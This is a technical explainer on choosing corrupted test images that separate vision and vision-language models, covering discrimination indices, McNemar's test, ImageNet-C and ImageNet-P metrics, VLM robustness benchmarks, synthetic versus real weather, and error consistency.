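# Choosing test images that separate vision models under image degradation

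## What makes a test image separate one model from another

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns an answer about it. An image classifier returns a label, such as "bus", while a vision-language model (VLM) answers a written question about the image. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images with known answers. Many of those images are sharp and well lit, but everyday cameras also produce images degraded by motion blur, grain from poor light, blocks from heavy compression, or fog. Researchers call such a change a corruption if nobody designed it to fool the model, and they usually grade its severity from 1 to 5.

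Corruption tests produce many images, because each photograph gets a new version for every corruption at every severity. Many of these images can be useless for choosing between two models. For example, if both models recognise a bus through light fog, or both miss it in thick fog, the image affects their scores equally. Researchers have tried several ways to find images that do separate models. Some keep images that a model gets wrong or images on which models disagree. Others estimate how well each image discriminates between models, or look for answers that change as the corruption becomes more severe.

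### The response matrix

The usual starting point is a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item is an image with its label, or an image with a question and answer options. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses this layout, and in the simplest version each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The average of a row is then that model's accuracy. The columns describe the items, and two properties of a column matter here.

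Difficulty is the simpler measure. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes it as the pass rate, the share of models that get the item right, so a low value means a hard item. Examiners often do the reverse. *Discriminative Item Analysis*, Cal State East Bay's guide for instructors, defines the index of difficulty as the percentage of students who got the question wrong. It therefore helps to check which convention a paper follows.

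Discrimination is how well success on the item tells better models from worse ones. The classical index, which goes back to Truman Kelley's work on school tests in 1939, takes three steps. Score every model on the whole set. Take the best 27% and the worst 27%. Then subtract:

D = (share of the top 27% that get the item right) − (share of the bottom 27% that get it right)

With 100 models, there are 27 in each group. If 24 of the top group and 9 of the bottom group recognise the bus, D is 0.89 − 0.33, or about 0.56. D is 0 for an image that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. Between those extremes, an image's difficulty limits how high D can be. Cal State East Bay calculates this limit by adding the two groups' percentages and, if the sum is over 100, subtracting it from 200. For the bus, the limit is 0.78, compared with the actual D of 0.56.

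The figure of 27% is partly arbitrary. Feldt (1963), in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis*, worked out which group size gives the most precise estimate of the correlation between an item and the overall score. He found that 27% is best only when the true correlation is close to zero; at a correlation of 0.4, the best groups are the top and bottom 20%. He recommended keeping 27% because it lost so little precision. The number of models is a bigger worry for AI work. Examiners have hundreds of students, but a researcher with ten models has only two in each group once 27% is rounded down, so D can take only five values and one lucky guess changes it by 0.5.

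A common alternative to comparing the two tails is to use every model and correlate success on an item with the score on all the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) does this for 66 language models on 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One question reached a correlation of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative, which means that some models with strong results elsewhere did worse on them than weaker models. A negative correlation is usually a reason to inspect the item, because the question may be ambiguous or the answer key wrong. A mislabelled photograph has the same effect, since strong models name what is in the picture and are marked wrong.

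A test item can be hard and still separate models poorly. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) reports an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. It analyzes 29 models with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates item properties and model ability together. Engineering questions had the highest median difficulty of any subject (1.65 on the statistical model's scale) and the lowest median discrimination (0.77). Questions on computer science and AI were among the easiest (about 0.10) and discriminated best (2.63). Twenty-nine models is a small sample for these estimates, and exam questions differ from degraded images. But the same mechanism applies to images, because every model is guessing once the degradation is severe enough.

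Both properties depend on the models tested as well as on the image. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that these indicators may change when the set of systems changes. Tristan Lopez, in *The Item Discrimination Index*, goes further and treats the values as descriptions of the sample of test-takers, because a narrow sample, or one far from the test's level, gives low values whatever the items are like. Many images will therefore appear to discriminate in a pool that spans a decade of vision models, but few will in a pool of five recent models of nearly equal strength. In practice, a general rise in ability seems to affect the estimates more than reshuffling similar models does. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that many items in MMLU-Pro, a successor built to be harder, had become easy for 72 models from after June 2024. Yet resampling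 a pool of 122 models, or leaving out one developer at a time, left the estimates fairly stable.

### Two models, 1,000 images

The case of just two models shows what selection can and cannot add. Suppose models A and B both run on 1,000 images, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 700 | 60 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 200 |

Model A scores 76% on 1,000 test images and model B scores 74%. The 2-point gap comes entirely from the 100 images that only one model gets right, 60 for A and 40 for B. The 700 images that both get right and the 200 that both get wrong don't affect the gap, because they contribute equally to both scores.

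McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, works on those 100 alone. If the two models were equally accurate, each such image would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test asks how far the split departs from even:

(60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 20 / 10 = 2.0

By convention, a value beyond 1.96 counts as evidence of a difference, so A just passes. But *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses a squared version with a small correction for whole-number counts, which gives 19²/100 = 3.61, below the cutoff of 3.84. An exact coin-toss calculation gives about a 5.7% chance of a split at least this uneven, just above the usual 5% threshold. The result is suggestive and should be checked with more images.

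If we remove the 900 images on which the models tie, A scores 60% on the rest and B scores 40%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 20. The larger gap adds no evidence that A is better, because McNemar's statistic is still 2.0. It depends only on the 60 images that only A gets right and the 40 that only B gets right, and removing ties changes neither number.

An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of images, would hide this. Its statistic is about 1.0 on the full 1,000 images and about 2.8 on the selected 100, so the evidence seems to have nearly tripled even though there are no new observations. Dietterich found that this test has a high rate of false alarms in some situations, and he recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that can be run only once.

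Selecting images saves labels and computation. An image on which A and B give the same answer cannot separate them, whatever its true label, so nobody needs to label it. Labeling 100 of the 1,000 images at random gives an expected split of 6 to 4 and a statistic of about 0.6, whereas labeling the 100 images on which the models disagree gives a statistic of 2.0. In practice, some of those labels won't help, because two models can give different answers and both be wrong. Getting more evidence requires finding more disagreements in a larger pool. At the same rates, 10,000 images would yield a split of 600 to 400 and a statistic of 6.3.

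A and B have to run on all 1,000 images to find the ones they disagree on, so the method saves computation only when the next model runs on just the 100 selected images. Those 100 may not be useful for testing the next model, because they were selected based on where A and B disagree.

Selection can also create an artificial difference between models. If only the images that B got wrong are kept, 260 remain, of which A gets 60 right and B gets none. McNemar's statistic rises to 7.7, but this figure is meaningless because the selection rule guaranteed that B would score zero. The two-way rule above avoids this by keeping the images that either model got wrong.

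The statistic compares two finished models. Dietterich notes that it does not measure how the result would vary with different training data, so a claim that one training method beats another needs several training runs. The statistic also assumes that the images are independent. One photograph at five severities fills five columns of the response matrix, but the five answers tend to be correlated, so counting them as independent observations overstates the evidence.

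### Accuracy, loss and stability

So far "right" has meant right on whatever image the model saw. When images are degraded, that leaves at least three things a test could measure. Accuracy on damaged images is the share of them that a model gets right. Loss is the drop in accuracy from the clean images to the damaged ones. Stability is how rarely the model's answer flips (changes between two versions of the same image), whether or not either answer is correct.

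One item is enough to pull the three apart. Suppose five models see a photograph of a bus, first clean and then blurred:

| Model | Answer, clean | Answer, blurred | Right when blurred | Loss | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | bus | bus | yes | 0 | no |
| Q | bus | truck | no | 1 | yes |
| R | truck | truck | no | 0 | no |
| S | truck | bus | yes | −1 | yes |
| T | truck | van | no | 0 | yes |

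Model R is perfectly stable but wrong both times. If it answers "truck" to every bus at every severity, it will show no flips, no loss and no correct answers. The image separates P from R on damaged accuracy but not on loss or stability. It separates Q from R on loss and stability but not on damaged accuracy, since both fail on the blurred image. R and T differ only in stability. An image can therefore have a high discrimination index in a matrix of right answers and an index of zero in a matrix of flips, so a set chosen for one purpose may be poor for another.

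Across whole test sets, the model that loses less accuracy can also be the worse choice for degraded images. A model that falls from 90% to 70% loses 20 points and one that falls from 60% to 55% loses only 5, but the first is still the better choice for reading foggy pictures because it gets more of them right. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of basic visual skills in VLMs, sensibly reports accuracy on the original photographs, average accuracy after noise, blur and snow, and the difference between them. That difference is a net figure, so it can hide how many answers changed. If blur turns 10 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, accuracy over 100 images falls by 2 points, although at least 18 answers have changed. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that accuracy can even rise under mild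 corruption through unstable changes from wrong to right.

A vision model can give the same answer to every altered version of an image and still be wrong. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each image, mostly with mild changes such as shifts of a few pixels, slight rescaling, rotation by 30 degrees or a line of overlaid text. They counted an item as visually stable if the model's answer never changed. On NaturalBench, a set of simple but tricky questions about photographs, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was stable on 71% of items. It answered 88% of those correctly, so its answers were stable but wrong on 8 to 9 of every 100 items in the full set. Its accuracy over all items was just under 79%, which implies about 56% on the unstable ones. Stability is therefore a useful hint that an answer is correct,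 but it doesn't replace checking the label.

### Three tests for a selected set

A chosen set of images always separates at least the models used to choose it. Three further checks determine whether the set is worth using.

The chosen set should separate held-out models, meaning models that played no part in choosing it. The scores of the selector models, whose responses decided which images went in, are partly fixed by the selection, as B's zero was above. Zhang and colleagues tested selection on held-out models using SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a benchmark of 2,277 questions about images. They used ten models to choose small subsets, then measured how well each subset reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the other 83. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. With 10 questions, an established method that clusters items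 by the selector models' responses reached 0.65, against 0.61 for questions drawn at random. With 50 questions, the established method reached 0.78 and random choice 0.86. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which uses the models' internal activations, did slightly better than random at both sizes. These methods look for representative items rather than discriminating ones, so the results do not rule out other kinds of selection, but they do make a random subset of the same size the obvious baseline.

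The ordering of the models should also repeat on new images. A search through thousands of images for high discrimination will turn up some that scored well by luck. If 100 models guessed independently on 10,000 images and were right half the time, roughly 200 of those images would still show a discrimination index of about 0.3 or more. Applying the same selection rule to images outside the first search tests whether the models come out in the same order.

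Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested subsets of text benchmarks using both models and questions that had not been used to choose the subsets. They chose subsets from one half of each benchmark and tested them against the other half. Subsets drawn from a whole benchmark did almost as well on the unseen half, while subsets drawn separately for each subject did slightly worse. This is encouraging, but the subsets could separate models only coarsely to begin with. When two models were less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method using 10 questions ranked them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With about 250 questions or more, random choice was competitive with the selection methods.

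The hardest property to check is predictive validity, which a test set has if its results forecast failures in use. The model that ranks lower should fail more often once deployed, or the images a model fails on in the test should resemble those it fails on later. Checking this requires a record of failures from outside the test, which is slow to collect. There is little reason to assume that test results will match failures in use. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that ranking computer vision methods on new domains is "far from being an easy or solved problem".

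A test set can pass the other two checks and still fail this one, because its items can separate models consistently for the wrong reason. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from a text test of simple deduction, with questions about which animal a character fears. When the 1,000 items were grouped by how models responded to them, the groups followed the correct answer. All 240 items in one group had the answer "sheep", and 326 of 329 in another had the answer "wolf". The models apparently differed partly in how readily they named certain animals. New questions from the same template would probably have produced the same ordering, even for held-out models. Artificially blurred images could have the same problem if they rank models by their tolerance of one blurring formula and a shaking phone blurs pictures differently.

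## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P: simulated damage applied to every image

The simplest way to test vision models on damaged images is to damage every image in a collection and keep them all. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Their ImageNet-C test set measures how many corrupted photographs a classifier gets wrong, and their ImageNet-P test set measures how often its answer flips when a photograph changes slightly. They did not use any model's responses to choose images for either set, so both sets are a natural baseline for methods that do.

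### Building the two sets

ImageNet-C starts from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which developers use to check classifiers after training. A program applies 15 types of corruption to each photograph, each at five severities. The table lists each corruption with the error rate of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of the clean photographs.

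| Group | Corruptions, with AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic stretching 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG compression 60.7% |

Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption from photograph to photograph, so each one gets its own pattern of fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

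Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. Earlier researchers had found that training on one type of blur did not prepare a model for other types. The release includes four extra corruptions for tuning, one from each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changed colour saturation.

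ImageNet-P turns each validation photograph into ten sequences, each applying a different mild change over more than 30 frames. In one sequence, the photograph shifts sideways one pixel at a time. In others, it tilts, brightens or has snow added. Most sequences create each frame by slightly altering the previous one, but the two noise sequences add fresh, faint noise to the clean photograph for every frame.

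### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others at the same severity number, as AlexNet's errors show. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's, one corruption at a time:

Corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog are 55%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 85%, which add up to 350. Another model's are 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which add up to 280. The model's corruption error for fog is 280/350, or 80%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this figure over all 15 corruptions. If the model matched AlexNet on the other 14, its mCE would be 98.7%.

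Dividing by AlexNet's errors also determines how much each corruption counts. One extra point of average error adds 1.8 points to the normalized error for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline model will work. Any baseline would put scores on a common scale, but a different one would change these weights and could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

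The relative version measures the decline from clean images. It subtracts each model's clean error at every severity before dividing:

Relative corruption error = (sum of the model's increases over its clean error) / (sum of AlexNet's increases over its clean error)

If the clean errors are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the model's increases in error add up to 280 − 5 × 24 = 160 and AlexNet's to 350 − 5 × 44 = 130. The relative corruption error is 160/130, or 123%. So the model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog, but its accuracy drops more between clean and foggy images.

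Under JPEG compression, the error rate of the classifier ResNet-50 rises by about 23 points, from 23.9% to about 47%, while AlexNet's rises by only 17, from 43.5% to 60.7%. ResNet-50 therefore has a corruption error of 77% but a relative corruption error of 132%.

### Flip rate

ImageNet-P needs no correct labels, because it only compares a model's answers with each other:

Flip probability = (comparisons in which the answer differs) / (all comparisons)

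Flip rate = (the model's flip probability) / (AlexNet's flip probability)

If a bus grows slightly brighter over five frames and a model predicts bus, truck, truck, truck, bus, its prediction changes in two of the four comparisons between consecutive frames. Its flip probability is therefore 50%. The flip rate divides this by AlexNet's flip probability, so if AlexNet's is 75%, the model's flip rate is 50/75, or 67%. For noise sequences, the formula compares each later frame with the clean first frame, so the same five predictions would give three differences in four comparisons, or 75%. The mean flip rate is the average flip rate over the ten kinds of change.

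Even mild changes often make a model change its answer between neighbouring frames. AlexNet's probability of such a flip was 4.9% for brightness, 23.5% for rescaling and 30.1% for shot noise. For ResNet-18, a later classifier, it was still 15.6% for rescaling.

### Scores then and now

These are the original results for seven classifiers trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. "BN" is batch normalization, a technique for stabilizing training.

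| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

The seven models rank in nearly the same order by mCE as by clean error, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Hendrycks and Dietterich also say that better accuracy explains most of the gains on corrupted images. They conclude from the relative column that robustness itself had barely changed since AlexNet, but that conclusion depends on a measure that favours weak models. AlexNet starts at 43.5% error, so its accuracy can fall by at most 56.5 points, whereas ResNet-50's can fall by 76.1.

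ImageNet-C is most informative when its ranking of models differs from the ranking on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C (73.4% against 76.7%). Rankings can also differ between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower flip rate on ImageNet-P.

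Newer models have improved on the 2019 scores. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image encoder that learns from photographs without labels, and compares it with other recent encoders by training a simple linear classifier on top of each. DINOv3 has the best ImageNet-C score at 19.6, followed by PEcore at 22.7 and DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, at 24.1. The results table doesn't specify whether these are plain error rates or figures on the AlexNet scale. AlexNet's average error over the 15 corruptions is about 79%, so DINOv3 gets about 20% of the corrupted images wrong if the scores are plain error rates, or roughly 15% if they are on the AlexNet scale. Its error on clean images is 11.6%. The encoders also ran on images of 448 × 448 or 512 × 512 pixels, so training is not the only difference from the 2019 models. The table has no ImageNet-P scores.

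### The price of keeping every image

Keeping every image means including many that don't separate two models. SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, gets about 97% of the impulse-noise images wrong and AlexNet gets 92% wrong, so they get about 3% and 8% right. Even if the two models never succeed on the same image, at most about 11% of the impulse-noise images can separate them, and both models fail on the rest.

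Strong models tie mainly on images that both get right. If two models get 20% and 23% of the corrupted images wrong, at least 57% of the images are classified correctly by both. The share that only one model gets right, and that therefore separates them, could be as high as 43% if their mistakes never overlap, or as low as 3% if the better model fails only where the other does too. The exact share can't be calculated from the average scores alone.

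Running every model on 3.75 million images also takes a lot of compute, but the average then measures performance on all of ImageNet's validation photographs under 15 named corruptions, with no influence from earlier models. A developer who can't run the whole set can draw images at random and still estimate the same quantity. With 1,000 random images and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error is about 1.3 points. A set of images on which models disagree gives no such estimate, because its error rate depends on the models used to select it. Keeping the full pool also leaves selection open for later. Sui and colleagues, for instance, reuse the same corruptions in Bench-C but keep only questions whose answers change.

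The pool is known, but it isn't a sample of everyday photography. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but the mCE gives frosted glass the same weight as JPEG compression. Most phone apps surely process far more compressed pictures than ones taken through frosted glass.

### Do five severities cover visible damage?

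Each severity level is a preset in a program, so the same level can affect two photographs differently. Adding brightness washes out a bright picture but may make a dark one easier to see. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measured the visible damage in each image using Visual Information Fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. On their scale, 0 is an undamaged image and 1 is an image with nothing left to see.

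Shen and colleagues divided this scale into narrow bins and counted a bin as covered if at least 20 images fell into it. For nine corruptions, the five presets covered between a third and three-fifths of the scale:

| Corruption | Share of the scale covered |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% |
| Defocus blur | 54% |
| Shot noise | 46% |
| Frost | 44% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% |
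| Impulse noise | 38% |
| Motion blur | 33% |
| Frosted glass blur | 33% |

Their alternative is to draw the corruption's strength at random from its whole range. This covered 59% to 100% of the scale, using 50,000 images per corruption instead of ImageNet-C's 250,000.

The gaps changed some comparisons between models. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images with damage below 0.5, so models that cope with heavy noise score better on it. SIN and SIN_IN_IN are two versions of a classifier trained on artistically restyled photographs. SIN was more accurate on ImageNet-C's noisy images, but SIN_IN_IN was more accurate over the full range of damage. Two versions of another classifier, NoisyMix, scored nearly the same on ImageNet-C but differed more on the wider test. These changes are between versions of the same classifier in a group of 21 models, so they don't suggest that the whole ranking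 is wrong.

A test meant to separate models doesn't necessarily need to cover the whole scale. Models mostly tie on images near either end, so gaps there may matter little. Missing the whole lower half for Gaussian noise is more worrying, because many cameras probably produce mild noise. But weighting every level of visible damage equally doesn't match real use any better unless those levels occur equally often. The fidelity formula also works only for changes to pixel values, so it can't grade a shift or a rotation.

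### The same approach for vision-language models

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images. They used 42 corruptions at three severities and 7 on-or-off changes, such as flipping the picture upside down, for 133 settings in all. They ran 11 open models from four families, nine of them in the main comparison. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests what is visible in a picture, and MMMU-Pro, which tests expert reasoning. To keep the evaluation manageable, they sampled 20% of each (869 and 532 questions), balancing by category and not selecting by difficulty.

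Changes to shape and resolution did the most harm. On MMBench, the worst single setting lowered the accuracy of each of the nine models by 26 to 34 points. The most damaging settings were strong "upsampling", a resampling operation, and strong elastic stretching. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by an average of 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered it by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these changes disturb the small square patches that most such models cut an image into, whereas brightness, noise and compression leave the layout intact. They did not test this directly.

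The drop in scores did not follow the severity labels. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. This comparison proves little, since "low" and "high" are set separately for each corruption. More surprisingly, mild glass blur did more harm than medium, and medium more than strong, on both question sets. Either the models react strangely to this corruption, or its three settings do not form a proper scale of difficulty. In both cases, picking the highest severity would not have produced the hardest images.

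A less harmful corruption can separate models as well as the most harmful one. Every model lost many points under its worst setting, and the losses differed by less than 8 points between the most and least affected models. Strong shot noise did much less damage overall but separated model families just as well, lowering Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1. Most low-severity corruptions had little effect, with between 64% and 90% of the 42 lowering MMBench scores by at most one point, depending on the model.

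A question can also fail to test vision. Saxena and colleagues ran each model without the image and called the resulting drop in accuracy its visual gain. The visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Corrupting an image can't reveal much if the model can answer without it. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored slightly higher on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones, by about half a point on average. That is only two or three of the 532 questions, so it is better to treat the difference as no effect.

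The study also reports mCE, using the weakest model on clean images as the reference instead of AlexNet. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE at 62.9%, with Gemma as the reference at 100%. Qwen's error on clean images was 9.3% and Gemma's was 14.7%, a ratio of 63%. The corrupted images therefore added almost nothing to the comparison between these two models. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between clean error and mCE is about 0.85, so mCE is still largely a measure of general accuracy.

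*R-Bench* (2024) aims to reflect more closely how images reach a model. It describes 33 kinds of corruption across seven steps from the user's camera to the model's input, and tests 20 models on 2,970 human-labeled question-answer pairs. The paper describes collecting images before and after corruption, and scores both absolute robustness and robustness relative to the clean image.

Later researchers describe R-Bench inconsistently. *CLEAR* (2026) criticizes it for supplying damaged images without clean counterparts or systematic control of severity. *Robust-U1* (2026), which presents a model that tries to restore an image before answering, reports R-Bench results at three increasing intensities. Researchers may be using different parts of the release, since the experiments in *CLEAR* use a portion called R-Bench-Dis. The difference matters because measuring how much a model's performance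 drops on damaged images requires the clean versions.

On R-Bench, Robust-U1's lead over the other models grew as the damage got stronger. This suggests that stronger damage separated these particular models better, although the result comes from Robust-U1's developers.

### Simulated weather and real weather

All these sets use simulated damage, so their value depends on whether simulated damage ranks models in the same order as real damage. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used models trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from 50 cities in and around Germany, photographed in ordinary weather.

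They scored each model separately on simulated and real damage. The simulated damage was the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, applied to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The real damage came from ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over the classes.

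The paper doesn't give the total number of models. It lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) for Cityscapes, and some of them ran at two crop sizes. The table shows the published Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the scores follow a straight line. The intervals are approximate 95% ranges, calculated as if there were 26 independent models.

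| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing models, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. Scoring each model on its worst corruption instead of the mean gave a slightly higher correlation, and other accuracy measures gave broadly similar results. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) repeats the claim in a study of 76 segmentation models on four datasets, but it is not an independent check because it comes from the same group.

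The conclusion is too strong for these numbers. With a correlation of 0.759, the simulated scores account for about 58% (0.759²) of the variance in the real scores, and the unexplained 42% is enough to reverse the order of many closely scored pairs of models. The results for fog and night are much weaker, and both ranges include zero. Many of the models share a backbone or an architecture, so they are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably wider. Agnihotri and colleagues themselves say that simulated fog and brightness fail to capture the real conditions.

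Oddly, simulated frost also tracked real fog better than simulated fog did. They suggest that frost lays a partly transparent picture over the scene, which may resemble fog to a model. With so few models, the gap between 0.680 and 0.349 could also be partly chance. Either way, a corruption's name doesn't reliably indicate which real condition it tracks.

General model quality could produce much of the overall agreement, because a better segmentation model tends to do better on any street scene, foggy or clear. If accuracy on clean images correlated at 0.85 with both the simulated and the real scores, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, between the two, even if simulated and real weather had nothing else in common. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report whether simulated damage predicts the ACDC scores better than clean accuracy does, which would be the useful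 comparison. In the broader benchmark, models with transformer backbones, a newer type of network, did better both on clean images and under simulated corruption, so one design choice can raise both scores.

Finally, the study compares models, but choosing test images requires evidence about individual images. Two models could rank in the same order in simulated and real fog yet fail on different objects, such as parked cars in simulated fog and distant pedestrians in real fog. The Cityscapes and ACDC scores come from different photographs, so they can't show whether the scenes that are hard under simulation are also hard in real weather. To check that, researchers would need to photograph the same scene in clear weather and in real fog, add simulated fog to the clear photograph, and see whether the same models fail on both foggy versions.

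## How many ImageNet images separate models at all

Many of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs fail to separate models even without degradation. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding and colleagues (2021) compared classifiers' right and wrong answers image by image. On more than half of the photographs, nearly all the classifiers were right or nearly all were wrong.

### Trivial and impossible images

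Meding and colleagues began with 13 variants of the classifier ResNet-18. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the photographs and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. On the remaining 37.5%, or about 18,750 photographs, at least one variant was right and at least one was wrong.

These variants are closely related, so much of their agreement is unsurprising, but 11 very different models produced a similar split, with 46.0% of the photographs "trivial", 11.5% "impossible" and 42.5% in between. For this group the rule allowed one exception, so a photograph counted as trivial if at least ten of the 11 models classified it correctly. Meding and colleagues call this pattern dichotomous data difficulty, because most images are either trivial or impossible for the models tested.

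Chance can't explain the pattern. If 13 models each got two-thirds of the photographs right independently, they would all be right on only about 0.5% of them and almost never all be wrong.

The exact shares depend on the models and the rule. Adding a 14th variant to the first group could shrink the two unanimous sets but not enlarge them. Because the second rule allows one dissenter, more than 42.5% of the images could be useful. If only the best of the 11 models recognises a photograph, the rule counts it as impossible, even though it is evidence that this model is better than the others.

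Human observers predicted which images were trivial and which were impossible for the networks with 81.4% accuracy, whereas guessing would give 50% if the two kinds were equally common. A person could therefore discard many useless images before running any model. The result covers only these two extremes, so it doesn't show that people can pick out the images in between.

### Error consistency

To measure how alike two models are, Meding and colleagues used error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, had introduced for comparing networks with people. It measures whether two models succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then:

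Expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency (κ) = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both models get right or both get wrong. A κ of 1 means the models always succeed and fail together, 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less than that. Models A and B from the earlier example scored 76% and 74% on 1,000 images and differed on 100 of them, so their observed agreement is 0.90. Their expected agreement is about 0.62, which gives a κ of 0.73.

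Networks often reach values this high. Geirhos and colleagues tested images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these images, κ was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. It averaged 0.33 between two people and was only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the proportion of results one model copies from another. If two equally accurate models have a κ of 0.7, it is as if the second copied 70% of its right-or-wrong results from the first and produced the rest independently.

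This reading fails when the models' accuracies differ. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 60% can agree on at most 70% of images, which limits κ to 0.29 even if the weaker model never succeeds where the stronger one fails. A low κ can therefore mean that one model is much better. Small test sets also add noise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images.

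Meding and colleagues found an error consistency of around 0.7 on the full ImageNet validation set. It fell when they removed the trivial and impossible images, and they concluded that those images had been masking pronounced differences between the models.

### How much of the fall comes from the selection

The procedure itself causes some of that fall. With only two models, removing every image on which they agree leaves only images on which they disagree. For A and B, κ drops from 0.73 to −0.92, although neither model has changed.

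A larger group of models weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose that two of the ResNet-18 variants each get half of the contested images (37.5% of the total) right. If their κ is 0.7 on the full set, they must agree on about 65% of the contested images, which gives a κ of about 0.29 there. The lower κ follows entirely from the higher one and the sizes of the image groups, so it is not further evidence that the models differ.

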